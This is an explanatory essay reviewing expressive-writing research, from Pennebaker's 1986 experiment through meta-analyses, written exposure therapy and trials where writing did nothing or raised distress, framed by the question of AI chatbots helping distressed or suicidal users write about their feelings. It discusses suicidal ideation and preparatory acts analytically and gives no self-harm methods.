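# Helping a distressed person write about their feelings: when it helps and when it harms

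## What expressive writing is, and what it would mean to rehearse self-harm

People in distress sometimes ask AI chatbots to help them write about their feelings in journals, poems, stories, letters they won't send and, in some cases, suicide notes. Some of this resembles expressive writing, an exercise psychologists have studied since the 1980s, in which a person writes about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a stressful event for 15 to 30 minutes on several days. The exercise helps modestly on average. But its designers did not have in mind a chatbot that writes back, and some of the requests may have nothing to do with making sense of an event.

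Two people might each ask a model for help with a letter to a sister about wanting to die, and a stranger might not be able to tell the letters apart. One person has felt this way since a divorce, wants to put it into words, and will keep the letter in a drawer. Helping may do this person some good, and refusing may leave them alone with something they had just managed to say. The other has chosen a day to die and wants the sister to find the letter, so helping could mean taking part in the preparation of a suicide. The model can use only the conversation to judge which case it is.

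### The 1986 experiment

Research on expressive writing began with *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (Pennebaker and Beall, 1986). Surveys had suggested that people who kept a trauma to themselves had more health problems than people who told someone. Pennebaker and Beall wanted to know whether writing would help when nobody responded to it. They randomly assigned 46 healthy psychology students to four groups, and every student wrote for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. One group did control writing, a comparison task that is usually a factual account of a neutral subject. These students described their shoes or living room. The other three groups wrote about upsetting experiences of their own. One group gave only the facts, one only their feelings, and one both.

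Each student wrote alone in a closed cubicle, then put the essay, marked with a number instead of a name, in a box by the door. The essays dealt with deaths, break-ups, family fights and, in a few cases, sexual abuse. One student reported having considered suicide. Expressive writing therefore included dark material from the start, although Pennebaker and Beall had not selected anyone for being in distress.

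| What the group wrote about | Change in negative mood after a session | Illness visits per student before the study | Illness visits per student after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral subject (control) | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings only | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts only | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The students who wrote about both facts and feelings left the cubicle in the worst mood, and they were the only ones whose visits to the student health centre did not go up. This is more exact than the usual summary, "fewer doctor visits". The count before the study covered about eleven weeks and the count after it six months, so some rise was to be expected. The numbers were also small, working out to 16 later visits among the 12 control students and 6 among the 11 who wrote about facts and feelings. The difference between groups fell just short of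 the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), and Pennebaker and Beall called their results "promising rather than definitive". Only one student went to the counselling centre for psychological reasons all year, so the experiment could not show whether writing helps or harms people in crisis.

### The standard protocol and the chat window

Later researchers kept most of the design. *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997) describes the standard protocol, in which people write for 15 to 30 minutes a day on three to five days. The experimenter asks them to "really let go" and explore their deepest emotions and thoughts about an important emotional issue, promises confidentiality, and tells them not to worry about spelling. The only rule is to keep writing until the time is up. Nobody gives them feedback. Researchers still work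 from this protocol. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, a 2026 review, lists five studies that used it and seven that adapted it.

A request to a chatbot differs from the protocol in all of these features. The protocol's instructions are deliberately broad. Kacewicz, Slatcher and Pennebaker, in *Expressive Writing*, report that the exercise usually works less well the more an experimenter constrains the topic. When researchers asked people who had lost their jobs to write about the loss, fewer than half of the essays dealt directly with it; the rest were about marriages, children, money and health. A chatbot user chooses the task and can make it as narrow as they like.

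The user also chooses when to start and when to stop, since a chat is available on the night of an upheaval and has no fixed last session. Kacewicz and colleagues advise clinicians to wait at least one to two months after an upheaval, because distraction and detachment may be healthy at first. They think three to five sessions may be enough, and they have seen people write more and more without reaching closure.

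The protocol keeps the writing almost entirely private, and privacy seems to matter to people. In *My Sadness*, a study of writing about good, bad and neutral memories, healthy volunteers rated concerns about privacy and safety at 4.0 out of 5 for negative events and 2.7 for neutral ones. A chatbot user, by contrast, sends the text to a company's servers, and the model processes every line. Some people may find this less exposing than having a person read it and others more so, but trials of private writing cannot settle the question.

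Baikie and Wilhelm (2005), in *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing*, a guide for psychiatrists, include "Do not give feedback" in their suggestions for clinical use. A chatbot always gives feedback, and what it says could change the result. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people wrote for 15 minutes, and most of them then saw a response, supposedly from another anonymous participant. Responses that offered a different way of looking at the event lowered distress, while those that offered emotional support had no more effect than no response.

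Writing with a chatbot differs from the protocol in two other ways. First, the protocol provides for help from other people, while a chatbot user may have nobody. Baikie and Wilhelm recommend contact numbers in case of distress, and Wilhelm, who uses the exercise with patients who harm themselves, combines it with other treatment and prefers to have a follow-up appointment. Second, a chat has no control writing for comparison, so someone who feels better after an evening of writing with a model cannot know whether the writing, the company or the passing of a few hours helped.

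### Why writing might help, and whom it might then harm

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why the exercise helps. They were explaining a benefit, so we mostly have to infer what each account implies about harm, and the implications differ considerably.

The oldest explanation for why expressive writing helps is release from inhibition, though it has not been well supported. Pennebaker and Beall assumed that holding back thoughts and feelings takes bodily effort, which builds up as stress and makes people ill. Writing would help by letting that effort stop. But in their 1986 experiment, seven of the eleven students who wrote only about facts, and six of the eleven who wrote about facts and feelings, wrote at least once about something personal that they had largely kept from others. Only the facts-and-feelings group seemed to benefit, although inhibition could still explain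 this if the facts-only students were holding back their feelings. By 1997 Pennebaker accepted that evidence for this mechanism was lacking, since people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already told others about as from writing about ones they had kept secret. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) had people write about imaginary traumas, and according to Baikie and Wilhelm their physical health also improved. If inhibition were the whole explanation, writing would help people with secrets, do little for people who already talk freely, and harm hardly anyone unless the secret got out.

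Another account is that expressive writing works like exposure therapy for trauma, in which the patient returns to a memory repeatedly until the fear it sets off fades, a process called habituation. Sloan, Marx and Epstein (2005), in *Further examination of the exposure model*, tested this with students who had a trauma history and at least moderate post-traumatic symptoms. The students wrote three times, about the same trauma, different traumas or everyday events, and those who wrote about the same trauma each time had fewer psychological and physical symptoms later. But Kacewicz and colleagues describe an analysis of three earlier studies in which people whose essays were similar from day to day were, if anything, less likely to improve. Writing sessions are also much shorter than the 45 to 90 minutes that clinicians consider necessary for habituation. Perhaps both findings hold, and repetition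 mainly helps people who start with more fear.

On this account, the people at risk are those who start writing about a memory and stop while their distress is still high. A second danger is that habituation can weaken any fear, including a useful one. If a person repeatedly writes about their own future death rather than a past event, the fear that fades may have been helping to keep them alive.

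Pennebaker turned to a third idea, that writing helps people build a coherent account of what happened. He and his colleagues ran essays from six studies through a program that counts types of words. People whose health improved used more causal and insight words, such as "because" and "realize", as the days went on, and their disorganised descriptions turned into stories. Because this was only a correlation, Smyth, True and Souto tested the idea with an experiment in *Effects of Writing About Traumatic Experiences* (2001). They had 116 students write for 20 minutes. Some told the worst event of their lives as a story, some listed their thoughts and feelings about it in fragments, and some described neutral matters. The fragment writers did no better than the controls on any measure. Over the next five weeks, the story writers reported that illness restricted their activities less, but they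 didn't report fewer symptoms, and they avoided thinking about the event more than the others did. These results support the idea only weakly, since the students were healthy and wrote only once.

If writing helps by making a story coherent, it should not help people who repeat the same thoughts without making progress. But this explanation doesn't cover how the story ends. A story in which death follows logically from everything before it can be coherent and full of causal words.

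### Brooding, self-harm and rehearsal

Psychologists call repetitive thinking about one's distress and its causes rumination. Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003), in *Rumination Reconsidered*, divided it into reflective pondering and brooding, which is passive and self-critical. According to Whitmer and Gotlib (2011), in *Brooding and Reflection Reconsidered*, that study found that brooding, but not reflection, was associated with more severe depression over time. They caution that the finding came from a random community sample and that it was unclear whether it would hold among people who are currently depressed. This matters for anyone who wants to apply the distinction to chatbot users. Researchers also treat rumination as a possible moderator, something that changes the size or direction of an effect. *Maladaptive rumination moderates the effects of written emotional disclosure*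 examines it as a moderator of expressive writing's effect on women's blood pressure.

Brooding on paper may make someone feel worse even if they aren't considering any act. The other possible harm concerns action, and the terms for it come from public health. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without intent to die. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines suicidal ideation in its *Definitions* as "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide", which covers everything from a passing wish to a definite plan. Preparatory behaviour is an act that prepares for a suicide attempt before any injury can happen. In *Clinical tool*, a guide to classifying such behaviour, the term covers "anything beyond a verbalization or thought", including writing a suicide note. The Indian Health Service, a US federal health agency, uses almost the same wording.

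Under these definitions, some writing counts as ideation and some as an act. A poem about wanting to die puts a thought into words, so it would be ideation at most, while a suicide note is an act. The two could share most of their sentences, but they differ in what the writer means to do. A written plan is harder to classify, because planning counts as ideation but anything beyond words and thoughts counts as preparation.

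Rehearsal is writing that practises, plans or prepares for self-harm, as opposed to writing about the wish for it. The term is a hypothesis about what some writing does, not an established diagnostic category, and whether such writing raises risk at all is an empirical question. The hypothesis can mean two things. Writing might itself move a person towards the act, by wearing down fear or filling in a plan, in which case a model that declines to help could slow them down. Or it might only be a sign that the person is already close to acting. Declining would then do nothing about the danger, and may end the only conversation in which the person has revealed it.

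### What people ask for, and how much help they get

The form of a request gives only a limited indication of its purpose. A journal is closest to the exercise in the trials. An unsent letter is addressed to someone, and the writer could still decide to send it. Kacewicz and colleagues tell therapists to encourage people who would rather write poems to do so. Fiction gives the writer some distance from the feelings, and the experiment on imaginary traumas by Greenberg and colleagues suggests that writing about invented events can do some good. But fiction also allows a person to work out a plan for self-harm under a character's name. The suicide note is the only one of these forms that the official definitions already treat as preparation, but a novelist may need one for a chapter, or a person who survived a crisis may want to set down what they would have written.

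The amount of help doesn't depend on the form of the writing. Scaffolding means asking questions or suggesting topics while leaving the words to the writer. A model's prompt might be "What happened next?" or a suggestion to start with the morning of the funeral. Co-writing means supplying words, from a single corrected line to a complete draft based on a one-sentence request. Comments on a finished page fall somewhere between, since the words remain the writer's but the comments can influence what they write next.

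None of the three accounts gives much reason to expect a complete draft to help. The person has disclosed only a sentence, spent little time with the memory, and received a coherent story without building it. The draft may just be useless to the writer of the letter in the drawer, but for the writer who has chosen a day, it completes part of the preparation.

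## What the pooled trials show about the average effect

In the late 1990s, expressive writing looked about as effective as many established psychological treatments. Later estimates range from a small benefit to none. These estimates come from meta-analyses, which average effect sizes across trials. An effect size (written d or g) is the difference between the writers' average and the controls' average, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

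### How the estimates fell

*Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) combined 13 randomised experiments with 806 participants and found an average effect size of 0.47. Smyth illustrated an effect of this size with a hypothetical illness rate of 61% among controls and 38% among writers. This average covers very different outcomes, including immune cells, school grades, finding a new job and mood. Psychological well-being improved by 0.66, while habits such as drinking and exercise hardly changed (0.03). One experiment with 40 people had an effect above 2, and without it the average drops to 0.41.

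Eight years later, Frattaroli pooled 146 studies, many of them dissertations, and found a correlation of r = .075 between being assigned to write and doing well afterwards. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) reports the new average as d = 0.15, which matches the conversion for groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

An average effect of 0.15 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen writer has about a 54% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen control, compared with 50% if writing had no effect. This assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The difference between the two people's scores then has a standard deviation √2 times that of either group, because both scores vary. The chance is therefore the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.15/√2, or about 0.106. The same calculation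 gives 63% for Smyth's effect of 0.47. The 54% figure is consistent with every writer gaining slightly, but also with some gaining a lot while others get worse.

Results for adolescents are similar. In *How effective are expressive writing interventions for adolescents*, Travagin, Margola and Revenson (2015) pooled 21 studies of people aged 10 to 18 and found an effect of 0.13. They called the evidence "promising but not decisive" and wanted researchers to modify the exercise, partly to reduce possible harm.

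Reinhold and colleagues tested whether expressive writing relieves depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults. They excluded trials that had selected people for trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), leaving 39 trials with 4,009 participants. The effect size in favor of writing was 0.09 just after the last session. At the first follow-up, six months later on average, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Samples with more severe depressive symptoms gained no more than others. Reinhold and colleagues concluded that three 20-minute sessions don't work as a treatment for depressive symptoms in people without PTSD, and suggested that future researchers could use expressive writing as the control condition.

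Guo (2023) reported a more positive result. According to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, Guo pooled 31 trials that all had a follow-up, with 4,012 participants in total, and found a benefit of 0.12 for depression, anxiety and stress combined. The benefit appeared only at follow-up, whereas Reinhold and colleagues had found a small effect immediately and none later.

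| Meta-analysis | Trials | Participants | Outcome | Effect (positive = writers did better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth, 1998 | 13 | Healthy people, mostly students | Health, well-being and functioning | 0.47 |
| Frattaroli, 2006 | 146 | Healthy and ill people | All outcomes | 0.15 |
| Travagin and colleagues, 2015 | 21 | Ages 10 to 18 | All outcomes | 0.13 |
| Reinhold and colleagues, 2018 | 39 | Physically healthy adults without PTSD | Depressive symptoms at follow-up | 0.03 |
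| Guo, 2023 | 31 | Healthy people and people with mild symptoms | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |

Guo's estimate, a benefit of 0.12, falls within the 95% confidence interval from Reinhold and colleagues, which runs from a benefit of 0.16 to a harm of 0.09. But much of that interval's width comes from one trial with an implausibly large effect of 2.1. Without that trial, the interval runs from a benefit of 0.03 to a harm of 0.06, and Guo's estimate lies outside it. Guo also counted anxiety and stress, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, the average benefit for a healthy person's distress is probably between zero and a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

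Reviewers have also looked for features of trials that predict larger effects, but their findings conflict. Frattaroli found that more sessions helped more, as did Reinhold and colleagues, but Smyth and Guo found that the number of sessions made no difference. Smyth found larger effects when sessions were spread over a longer period, while Guo found them when sessions were one to three days apart. Smyth also found larger effects in samples with more men, while Reinhold and colleagues found them in samples with more women. Because all these analyses compare whole trials, other differences between the trials can produce such patterns by accident, which makes the analyses a poor basis for telling anyone how often to write.

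More recent reviews focus on particular groups. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of expressive writing* (2023) covers people with cancer and reports some benefits, though not necessarily in anxiety or depression. In *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues (2026) found seven studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and judged them too different to pool. Distress improved most consistently, but many participants stopped writing. In one online programme, 1,103 nurses enrolled, 430 finished at least one session and 154 finished all five. In another, 31 of the 58 people who began completed the programme, and their stress fell sharply. People who find the writing unbearable are presumably among the first to stop, so an average over those who finish may leave out the people it harmed.

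### Why the later estimates were smaller

Part of the fall from 0.47 comes from reviewers looking at different outcomes. Smyth's average included immune function, where the effect was largest, while Reinhold and colleagues covered only depressive symptoms. But Frattaroli also covered a wide range of outcomes and still found only 0.15, so the choice of outcomes can't explain the whole fall.

The size of the early experiments probably matters more. The 13 experiments Smyth pooled had 62 participants on average. With 31 people in each group, a difference has to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.15 standard deviations, a trial of that size can reach significance only by overestimating it. Researchers would need around 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

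This matters most if small trials with disappointing results stay unpublished. Smyth looked for such publication bias and found almost the same overall effect in published and unpublished experiments (0.48 and 0.47). Smyth also calculated that it would take 199 missing studies with no effect to make the result non-significant. Significance is a weak test, though, because about 28 such studies of average size would have been enough to reduce the average effect from 0.47 to 0.15. Publication bias is less of a worry for the later estimates. Reinhold and colleagues included dissertations and used a standard statistical check to estimate that no studies were missing from their set, although they couldn't get hold of seven that might have qualified.

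The statistical model changed too. Smyth weighted each experiment by the precision of its result, as in a fixed-effect model, which treats all trials as measurements of one true effect. Later reviewers mostly used random-effects models, which allow the true effect to differ from trial to trial. These models add the variance between trials to each trial's own variance, which makes the weights more equal and usually widens the margin of error. The switch is a reason to be less certain of Smyth's figure, but it doesn't explain why later figures were lower. Smyth's experiments average 0.54 when counted equally, so more equal weights would have raised the estimate.

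The choice of comparison group can make a larger difference than any of this. Gerger, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments compared with psychotherapy*, analysed 44 trials with 7,724 trauma survivors who had symptoms of PTSD. They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, the reviewer can also estimate how A compares with C.

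| Treatment | Advantage over a waiting list, at the longest follow-up |
|---|---|
| Neutral writing | 0.37 |
| Expressive writing | 0.43 |
| Enhanced writing (with a therapist or more directive instructions) | 0.81 |
| Psychotherapy for PTSD | 0.78 |

Expressive writing has a respectable effect of 0.43 compared with a waiting list, but only about 0.06 compared with neutral writing. Most of what people gained seems to come from something the two exercises share, which might be attention from researchers, the expectation of improvement or a quiet half-hour with a task. It's also possible that being on a waiting list makes people do worse than they otherwise would. The comparison isn't quite like for like, though, because PTSD was about twice as common in the waiting-list trials as in the neutral-writing trials.

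So whether writing helps depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. For someone who would spend the evening alone with nothing to do, trials that compare writing with a waiting list may be the closer match. But the benefit may then have little to do with the subject they write about.

### Structured writing for trauma

With an average effect of 0.81, enhanced writing looks nearly twice as effective as the plain exercise and about as effective as psychotherapy. Gerger and colleagues counted writing as enhanced if a therapist attended sessions or gave feedback, or if the instructions were more directive and changed between sessions. Enhanced writing usually also involved more or longer sessions, so the extra time could explain the extra benefit.

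There are other reasons to distrust the 0.81. Nine of the 15 trials of enhanced writing compared it only with a waiting list, and in all nine the researchers had helped develop the treatment they were testing. Participants on the waiting lists also started with slightly worse symptoms. When Gerger and colleagues removed these nine trials, the advantage of enhanced over plain expressive writing was no longer statistically significant. They rated all 44 trials as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

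The best-tested form of structured writing is written exposure therapy, which the psychologists Denise Sloan and Brian Marx developed for PTSD. It takes five weekly sessions, with no homework. A therapist first explains PTSD and the reasons for the treatment, and the patient then writes about the trauma for 30 minutes, following specific instructions. Afterwards the therapist briefly checks whether the writing caused any difficulty.

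*Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2022) compared the two treatments in 169 US service members with PTSD. Cognitive processing therapy is an established treatment in which patients learn over 12 sessions to question their beliefs about the trauma. The noninferiority trial aimed to show that written exposure therapy, which is shorter, isn't worse by more than 10 points on an 80-point symptom scale. Cognitive processing therapy was ahead by 4 points at ten weeks and by 0.3 at thirty weeks, both well within that margin.

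This is good evidence that five sessions of writing can match twelve of talking, but weaker evidence of how well either works. Symptoms fell by about 9 points in both groups, but there was no untreated group, so we can't tell how much they would have fallen anyway. Many participants also missed the later assessments, and when Sloan and colleagues counted how many people had clearly improved by week 30, they had results for only 68 of the 169. Among those, 47% of the writing group and 38% of the talking group had improved, which is not a significant difference.

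Lower dropout is often given as the other advantage of written exposure. Sloan told MD Magazine, in *Reducing sessions of PTSD therapy does not affect effectiveness*, that in an earlier trial with 126 adults, 6% dropped out of written exposure and 39% out of cognitive processing therapy. A 2023 trial compared written exposure with prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly describe the trauma aloud. The dropout rates were 12.5% and 35.6%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Written exposure therapy on par with prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD*. Such figures need care, because the difference can depend on the length of treatment. In the trial with service members, 24% of the writing group and 45% of the other group dropped out over the full course, but the rates were the same over the first five sessions. In that trial, at least, written exposure seems to have kept more people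 because it ended sooner.

The largest and most recent pooled estimate for written exposure is 1.18, from *Written exposure therapy as treatment for comorbid PTSD and SUD* (Fatima, Catchlove and colleagues, 2026), which combined six studies of people with both PTSD and a substance use disorder. This estimate compares patients with themselves before treatment, so it includes any recovery that would have happened anyway and shouldn't be compared with Frattaroli's 0.15 or even the 0.81 for enhanced writing. Among the service members, for example, symptoms fell by 0.54 standard deviations from before written exposure to thirty weeks, but the difference between the two treatments was close to zero.

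Written exposure differs from private expressive writing in several ways. The patient has a diagnosis and agrees with the therapist on a single event to write about. In *A Pilot Study of Twice-Weekly Group-Based Written Exposure Therapy for Veterans*, the clinician asked for sights, sounds and smells along with thoughts and feelings, and warned patients that their symptoms might get worse for a while. The clinician then read each account and told the patient privately if it left out emotions or drifted from the agreed event. Staff also monitored the patients' safety. An AI model could give much the same instructions and comments, but in this study someone had assessed the patients before they started writing and was there when they finished.

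### Positive writing

If writing about trauma is upsetting, people could write about something pleasant instead. Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 studies of this kind of writing in *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*. In the most common version, participants describe their best possible self, which is their life in a future where everything has gone as well as it could. Others write a letter of gratitude, relive a happy experience or look for some benefit in a bad one.

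The benefits were most consistent for well-being and positive feelings such as optimism, and less consistent for stress, anxiety and negative mood. This suggests that positive writing increases good feelings more than it reduces bad ones. The evidence is of low quality. Hoult and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies poor and none better than fair, according to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research. The most common control task was writing about time management, which might itself help a busy student. One of the experiments, by Antal and colleagues, shows why a control group matters. Students who wrote about positive experiences reported less depression and fewer suicidal thoughts a month later, but so did students who wrote about neutral topics.

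Benefits of this kind may not last. *Effectiveness and Moderators of Wise Interventions in Reducing Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms* pools 16 trials of very brief psychological exercises for young people, including gratitude exercises. The effects on depression and anxiety were small immediately afterwards and gone by six months. There were also signs of publication bias.

Hoult and colleagues consider positive writing much less risky to do alone than writing about trauma, because it doesn't cause the same short-term distress. That may be true of the people in these studies, but the review left out anyone being treated for a psychological condition, so it can't show that the same holds for seriously depressed people. Asking someone who sees no future to describe their best possible future could comfort them or remind them of what they think they have lost.

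### Whom the trials left out

Participants in most of these trials were not very unwell. Everyone in Smyth's experiments was physically and psychologically healthy. In the trials that Reinhold and colleagues pooled, 61% of participants were students and only 6% were patients with major depression as their main diagnosis. Guo's estimate covers healthy people and those with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. A pilot study by Maslej, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did recruit patients with depressive disorders and found no improvement in symptoms.

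Trials of written exposure therapy enrol people with a serious disorder, but they screen them for safety first. The 2022 trial excluded anyone whose risk of suicide called for crisis intervention. An earlier comparison, *A brief exposure-based treatment vs cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2018), excluded people at high risk of suicide or with psychosis. These precautions are sensible in an experiment, but they mean that the strongest results for writing come from people whom a clinician had already judged safe enough to take part.

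Some participants in the general trials must have had suicidal thoughts, since Smyth mentions that 11% of students in one experiment wrote about them. But a pooled average cannot show how those students fared.

The pooled results also provide little information about harm. Smyth measured short-term distress, which rose by 0.84 among writers, more than any benefit in the same review. Researchers usually regard this rise as an expected part of the exercise, and it was unrelated to how much people gained later. Gerger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine adverse events. They counted dropouts instead, but some people drop out because they feel worse and others because they feel better, and trials often don't record the reason.

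When researchers do ask about adverse events, they find some. In the first five visits of the 2022 trial, 81 participants reported 121 events, including illnesses and injuries unrelated to the treatment. The researchers judged 36 related to the study. More of these came from the writing group, and the most common complaint was anxiety.

Rare harms would be hard to find even with careful recording. The meta-analysis by Reinhold and colleagues covers 4,009 participants, of whom perhaps half did expressive writing. If the exercise caused a crisis in one writer in a thousand, there would be about two cases across all 39 trials, too few to distinguish from coincidence. At the same rate, there could be thousands of cases among the users of a chatbot with millions of users.

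## Trials in which writing did nothing or made some people worse

A claim that expressive writing backfired can mean three things. People may have felt worse during the sessions, as many do. Months later, they may have been no better off than people who wrote about something neutral. Or they may have been worse off by then than if they had never done the exercise, which is the only one of the three that would be lasting harm.

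A mood rating at the end of a session is enough to show distress. To show that writing brings no lasting benefit, researchers need a trial large enough to rule out a benefit worth having, because a small trial can easily miss one. To show lasting harm, they need a comparison group that ends up healthier than the writers, because a rise in the writers' symptoms could have another cause, such as exams or a custody dispute.

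Maslej, Srikanth and colleagues suggest in *Why Does Expressive Writing Affect Emotion?* that distress during writing sessions may reflect the processing that makes writing useful, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### The Hurricane Harvey trial

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded a third of Houston. *Unexpected effects of expressive writing on post-disaster distress* (Paquin, Bick and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that recruited 1,090 women who had been pregnant during the flood or had conceived within six months of it. The trial ran entirely online and was the largest test of expressive writing up to that time. Recruitment began almost six months after the flood, well past the one or two months that clinicians are usually told to wait.

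Paquin and colleagues randomly assigned the women to expressive writing, neutral writing or no writing. The expressive writing group was asked to write for 15 minutes a day for four days, on a differentitem each day: their worst fears about the flood, changes in their relationships, the most traumatic experience of their lives, and their worst conflicts or problems. They were also asked to write about what had helped them cope. The neutral writing group described their exercise, eating, health and work. Earlier meta-analyses had linked several features of this design, such as writing at home and having specific topics, to larger benefits, so the exercise had a fair chance to work.

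| Average score | Expressive writing | Neutral writing | No writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress two months later (0 to 88) | 12.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Depression two months later | 40.4 | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Sadness after a session (1 to 4) | 1.76 | 1.29 | – |
| Happiness after a session (1 to 4) | 2.03 | 2.68 | – |

Two months later the three groups were doing about equally well. The main outcome was post-traumatic stress, with higher scores meaning more symptoms. The expressive writers scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than the neutral writers (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.27) and 0.05 higher than the group that did no writing (−0.11 to 0.21). These intervals are consistent with at most a very small benefit, less than the modest average in the pooled trials, and with harm of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

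The trial is less informative about the women who were worst off. About a fifth of the sample started with symptoms above a common clinical cut-off. An analysis of these women alone gave similar results, but it included far fewer people. Women with more symptoms at the start were also less likely to finish the writing or answer the final questionnaire. Paquin and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, which is standard practice but can't show why a particular woman stopped.

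After the sessions, the expressive writers were sadder than the neutral writers by 0.85 standard deviations, almost exactly the rise Smyth found in 1998. Their sadness also increased over the four days, while the neutral writers' sadness declined. Paquin and colleagues think this suggests a dose-response relationship, in which more writing brings more sadness. But the women wrote about the flood first and about the worst trauma of their lives on the third day, so the rise may have come from the change of topic rather than the number of sessions.

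### Why the trial only suggests harm

Paquin and colleagues nonetheless concluded that writing might have increased post-traumatic stress in some women. They based this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. After the fourth session, the women rated how difficult and how valuable the writing was, and how depressed and how happy they had felt. Expressive writers found the task more difficult than neutral writers did. Across both groups, women who found it more difficult had more post-traumatic stress two months later, even after adjustment for their initial symptoms. Together, these two links make expressive writing appear to raise later symptoms by being difficult.

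The first link is solid because participants were randomly assigned to a kind of writing. The second is only a correlation, since how difficult women found the writing was not randomized. A woman who was already struggling with something the first questionnaire missed might have both found the writing harder and had more symptoms later, even if the writing had no effect on her.

The women's ratings of how valuable they found the writing make this explanation more likely. Those who found it more valuable also had more symptoms later, so the same method identifies finding the writing valuable as another route to harm. But finding an exercise valuable seems unlikely to cause trauma symptoms. Women with more on their minds probably got more out of writing and also had more symptoms two months later.

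The sizes don't quite fit either. The estimated effect through difficulty was 0.106 on a logarithmic scale, but the averages in the table imply a total difference of only about 0.09 between expressive and neutral writers. If difficulty caused that much harm, something else about expressive writing must have offset part of it. That could be true, since an exercise can help some people and hurt others, but Paquin and colleagues couldn't identify who they would be. They tested 13 possible moderators, from income to distress during the flood, and none changed the effect of writing on post-traumatic stress.

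### The comparison with psychological debriefing

The Harvey results reminded Paquin and colleagues of psychological debriefing, in which people go back over a traumatic incident in a single session, typically within days of it. They cite a 2002 review by Rose and colleagues, which found that debriefing is ineffective and may increase the risk of PTSD. Like expressive writing, debriefing focuses on extreme experiences, ignores whether the person is ready to revisit them, and offers no individual care afterwards.

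The comparison is a reason for caution, but it can't show that writing does the same damage. Debriefing happens once, soon after the event, with another person present, whereas the women in Houston wrote four times, alone, at least several months later. If debriefing fails because it comes too early, the warning applies much less to them than to someone who opens a chatbot on the night of a car crash. If it fails because nobody follows up, the warning applies to both. Rose and colleagues' finding, as Paquin and colleagues describe it, doesn't show which explanation is right.

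A diagnosis of PTSD doesn't seem to settle whether writing is safe, either. Researchers were asking whether it helps such patients at least as early as 1996, when Gidron and colleagues published a randomised trial, *Written disclosure in posttraumatic stress disorder*. The instructions may matter too. The women in Houston moved on to a new topic every day, whereas patients in written exposure therapy and the students who improved in *Further examination of the exposure model* kept to one trauma.

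### Does writing make brooding worse?

Rumination is the most obvious trait that might make writing harmful. Someone who already dwells on a painful event all day might only dwell on it more when told to write down their deepest thoughts.

The best-known evidence comes from *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation* (Sbarra and colleagues, 2013), a study of 90 adults who had separated from a spouse, on average about three months earlier. They wrote for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. One group did ordinary expressive writing, another told the story of the marriage with a beginning, middle and end, and a control group recorded daily activities without emotions or opinions. Up to nine months later, people who had been actively searching for meaning in the separation were worse off after either kind of expressive writing than after control writing.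 The type of writing made no difference for the others, according to a university news report, *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* (Blue, 2012).

Sbarra told Blue that asking people who are searching for meaning in their separation to go over it again "will intensify their distress". That explanation is reasonable, but the trial can't confirm it because every group wrote. Among the people who did control writing, those searching for meaning ended up with the least distress about the separation. Expressive writing may have hurt such people, or recording their days may have helped them. Sbarra thinks recording their days may have helped by getting people to stop dwelling on their thoughts and go back to organising their lives. Herbert, in *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, similarly suggests that thinking about lunch and laundry may distract brooders from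 their brooding.

It also isn't clear that this was a trial of brooding. Blue calls the affected people "high ruminators", but the published result concerns people searching for meaning. In a comment under APS's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some*, someone apparently from the research team described that search as a more temporary state than general rumination, and said the researchers wanted to know whether people in that state would gain the most from telling a story. They found the opposite, which doesn't fit well with the theory that writing helps by making events coherent. The evidence on storytelling after a separation is mixed, however, because a later study reported by Therapy Toronto suggested that it may reduce the harmful cardiovascular effects of the stress.

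Other trials found the opposite about brooding. In *Expressive Writing Buffers Against Maladaptive Rumination* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2008), 69 students wrote during their first semester at college. Among those who did expressive writing, those who brooded more had fewer depressive symptoms two, four and six months later than those who brooded less. Reflective pondering made no difference.

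Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker (2006), in *Benefits of Expressive Writing in Lowering Rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, argue that brooding is harmful because of self-judgement, as in "Why can't I handle things better?", rather than attention to distress as such. Brooders might therefore benefit from instructions to let go and explore their feelings, which might loosen that judgement. They tested this with students who had few depressive symptoms at the time of the study but had had marked symptoms in the past. Among students who habitually hid their emotions, those who wrote expressively had fewer depressive symptoms after six months and brooded less than those who wrote about managing their time.

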